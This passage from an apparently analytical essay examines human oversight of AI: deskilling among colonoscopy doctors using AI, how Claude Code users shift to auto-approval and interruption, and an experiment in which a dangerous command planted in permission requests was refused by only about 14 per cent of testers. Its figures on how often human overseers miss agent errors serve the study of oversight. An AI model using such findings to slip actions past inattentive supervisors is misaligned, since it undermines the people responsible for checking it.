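Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, argue that a user's knowledge of an AI system goes out of date more easily when the system is an agent. A developer may change an agent's model, instructions or tools, sometimes without the user noticing, and the agent's memory of earlier sessions can also change how it acts. Their paper is theoretical and has no data on how often this misleads people.

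### Loss of skill

Bainbridge predicted that operators who stop controlling a process by hand will lose the ability to take over. The best-known medical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

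Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI in late 2021. The software marked possible growths on the screen on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations to 22.4 per cent of 648. The true fall could plausibly be between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points.

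The 19 doctors had 28 years of experience on average, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

The study's design makes it hard to know whether AI caused the fall. All four clinics introduced the software, so none could serve as a comparison. Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists. The clinics performed 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. The new patients may have differed in unrecorded ways, and the doctors may have been more rushed.

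The researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they look for growths. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers this an important omission because withdrawal time could greatly affect how many growths they find. She also thinks that differences between the patients probably distort the comparison even after the adjustments.

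The results with AI add to the doubt about whether it made doctors worse. With the software on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations, below the 28.4 per cent they had achieved before they had it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that trials may therefore exaggerate the benefit of AI, because doctors have become worse at the unassisted examinations used for comparison. But different patients or busier clinics could have lowered detection both with and without AI. If AI alone were responsible, its introduction would have reduced detection across all examinations from 28.4 to 24.0 per cent, which would be surprising because the software raises detection in most trials.

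It is also unclear whether the doctors lost skill or only changed how they looked for growths. Budzyń and colleagues argue that the fall was not just a change over time, because the skills of such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in a few months. That reasoning also makes it less likely that the doctors forgot how to recognize a growth. A habit of waiting for the software's marks could form much faster. The paper cites an experiment in which people's eyes moved less during colonoscopy when they had AI, which is consistent with such a habit. The difference matters to a hospital because a doctor might drop a habit after a reminder, but lost skill would take practice to restore.

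*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, a later trial, measured how often 13 doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. It covered 5,013 examinations. For the seven inexperienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with AI and was 36.3 per cent after its removal. After the researchers adjusted for patients and other factors, these doctors' results before and after AI were almost the same, so they showed no sign of having lost skill or learned from the software.

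This does not refute the Polish study, whose doctors were all experienced. Beginners have less skill to lose, and what they were still learning during the trial could hide a loss. The trial's other six doctors were experienced, but six is too few to settle whether experts lose skill.

Even when people lose skill, the software may add more than they lose. Suppose the bladder software finds 90 per cent of tumours, and the urologist finds half of the rest. Together they find 95 per cent. If her skill declines and she finds only a fifth of the rest, they find 92 per cent, which may still be more than she ever found alone. The loss does much more harm when the software is not working, or if the hospital replaces it with a worse system.

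### Experienced users of AI agents

Programmers who use AI agents provide some of the best evidence on how people supervise AI as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses the use of Claude Code, the company's programming agent. By default, the agent asks for permission before each action, but users can approve everything automatically. People with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and those with about 750 used it in more than 40 per cent.

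More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for users with about ten sessions. A turn is the stretch of work the agent does before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users check each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On this view, experienced users are still vigilant but use their attention better. The Decoder's news report *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more sceptical, noting that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

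The rise in interruptions is weak evidence of vigilance. Users who approve each action can stop a bad one by refusing permission, but users who approve everything automatically can stop it only by interrupting, so interruptions would rise even if experienced users watched no more closely. To compare the two groups fairly, Anthropic would have to count refusals together with interruptions.

Users also often interrupt for reasons other than catching errors. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32 per cent of cases. In 17 per cent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in others the user already had enough help or had changed her mind.

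The comparison is also between people at different stages, and those who reach 750 sessions may have trusted the agent more from the start, because people who disliked it would have left.

Less checking can be reasonable if the agent has improved. Among Anthropic's staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. By Moray's standard, fewer interventions alone do not show complacency.

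A later experiment measured more directly whether people catch an agent's dangerous actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a research firm had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one of its permission requests with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

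This looks like complacency developing within a single session, but the pattern could also arise because testers who click quickly get through more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a programmer whose files were at risk. Anthropic published the figures to support its decision to replace most permission requests with an automated check, so it had a reason to emphasize how badly people do.

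The result makes the move to automatic approval look less worrying. If people stop only about one dangerous command in seven when the agent asks for permission, they lose little protection by turning the requests off. People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Anthropic reports that users reject 3 per cent of permission requests but 39 per cent of the plans the agent proposes, although some of the rejected plans will reflect a change of mind rather than an error in the plan.

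None of these figures measures how many errors experienced users miss. Anthropic could measure this by repeating the experiment with people at different levels of experience, and by comparing those who approve each action with those who watch and interrupt. If experienced users who auto-approve actions caught more planted errors than new users who approve each step, that would be good evidence of a better form of vigilance.

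### Which mistake will matter more?

Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2022 that strategies to curb aversion would probably matter more in the longer term than strategies to curb appreciation. One argument for this is that aversion does more harm as systems improve. For example, a person who is right in 80 of 100 cases makes 20 errors if she ignores a system, however good it becomes, whereas she makes fewer errors by following it without any checking as it improves.

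| System's accuracy | Extra errors if she ignores it | Errors if she always follows it |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 10 |
| 99% | 19 | 1 |

With the better system, even perfect checking could prevent only one error in 100 cases, while persuading an averse person to follow the system's advice would prevent 19.

Aversion can also be harder to correct than over-reliance. A person who stops using a system does not see it improve, so one bad week could put her off it for years. Someone who relies on it too much will eventually see it fail, at least when the failures are visible.

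The strongest reply is that aversion may largely fade without intervention. In the meta-analysis *Not all AI is created equal*, average aversion was much smaller in studies from 2020 onwards than in earlier ones. A more accurate system also gives people fewer errors to react to. In the simple model of trust above, the gap between trust and accuracy shrinks from 15 percentage points to 2 as accuracy rises from 90 to 99 per cent. Anthropic's users gave the agent more freedom as they gained experience, without any campaign to reduce aversion.

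People also hand over more work as systems improve, so the number of uncaught errors can rise even as the error rate falls. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a month, 1 per cent of them are wrong, and its user misses half of those errors. Five errors get through. A better agent takes 100,000 actions a month and only 0.1 per cent are wrong, but the user misses 90 per cent of the errors because she has mostly stopped checking. Now 90 errors get through.

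She also gets a hundred times as much work done, so this is not a reason to go back to the worse agent. The total harm depends on how bad the errors are. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 per cent of the actions agents took through its public interface were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If the same share of the errors were irreversible, somebody could undo most of the 90, provided they noticed them.

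The 2022 claim only compares aversion with appreciation, and a person can stop checking a system without preferring an algorithm's advice. A urologist who would rather have a second colleague than the software can still slip into watching for the software's outlines. Zerilli and his co-authors could therefore be right that appreciation needs little correction, even if complacency becomes the larger problem.

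Tackling aversion before complacency makes most sense where a system gives advice and clearly outperforms people, but they are still reluctant to use it. A hospital whose urologists ignore good software should deal with that before worrying about complacency. This order makes less sense for people who already leave long tasks to an agent every day, a way of working that was rare in 2022. They have mostly overcome their aversion, so it does little harm, but a single agent action they fail to catch could do serious damage.

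### How long do the remedies work?

Hardly any long-term evidence supports the two measures that Zerilli and colleagues favoured. *From testbeds to high-stakes work* (Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 104 experiments and field studies of human-AI teams and called for more research that follows teams over time and in real workplaces.

The 1996 experiment on manual control in dynamic task allocation lasted only 90 minutes. The Swedish screening trial followed women for up to two years after screening, so it is excellent evidence about patients. But its main results are averages over the whole trial, so they cannot show whether radiologists read scans less carefully at the end than at the beginning.

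The Polish colonoscopy study casts some doubt on the idea that regular unaided work keeps people alert. After the software arrived, the doctors still performed 47 per cent of their examinations without it. If AI did cause their detection rate to fall, working unaided about half the time was not enough to prevent it. Unaided work might help more if doctors got prompt feedback on what they had missed, but the study did not test this.

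The evidence on confidence displays comes from single sessions. In the betting game, a few wrong answers given with high confidence could spoil the benefit of the display for at least the next 45 questions. Nobody has shown whether people still look at a confidence figure after a year of seeing "95 per cent" beside most answers, or whether they notice when an update makes the figure less accurate.

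Even studies designed to track changes in trust are short. In *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures*, Rindfuss, Leary and colleagues (2025) had 12 people supervise a simulated satellite system on four separate days within a month. They note that most earlier studies using physiological measurements brought people into the laboratory only once. But their own participants worked with a different version of the system each day, so the experiment cannot show how trust in one system develops, even over a month.

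A hospital group could run the missing study with software it already uses. It could randomly assign urologists either to see confidence figures or to have regular sessions without the software, then test everyone on recorded examinations in which the software missed tumours after one month, six months and a year. To have a good chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 70 to 60 per cent, it would need about 350 such tumours for each group at each test, spread across many urologists. It would also have to record every software update, because a lower catch rate after an update might mean that the software was making different errors, not that the urologists were checking less carefully.
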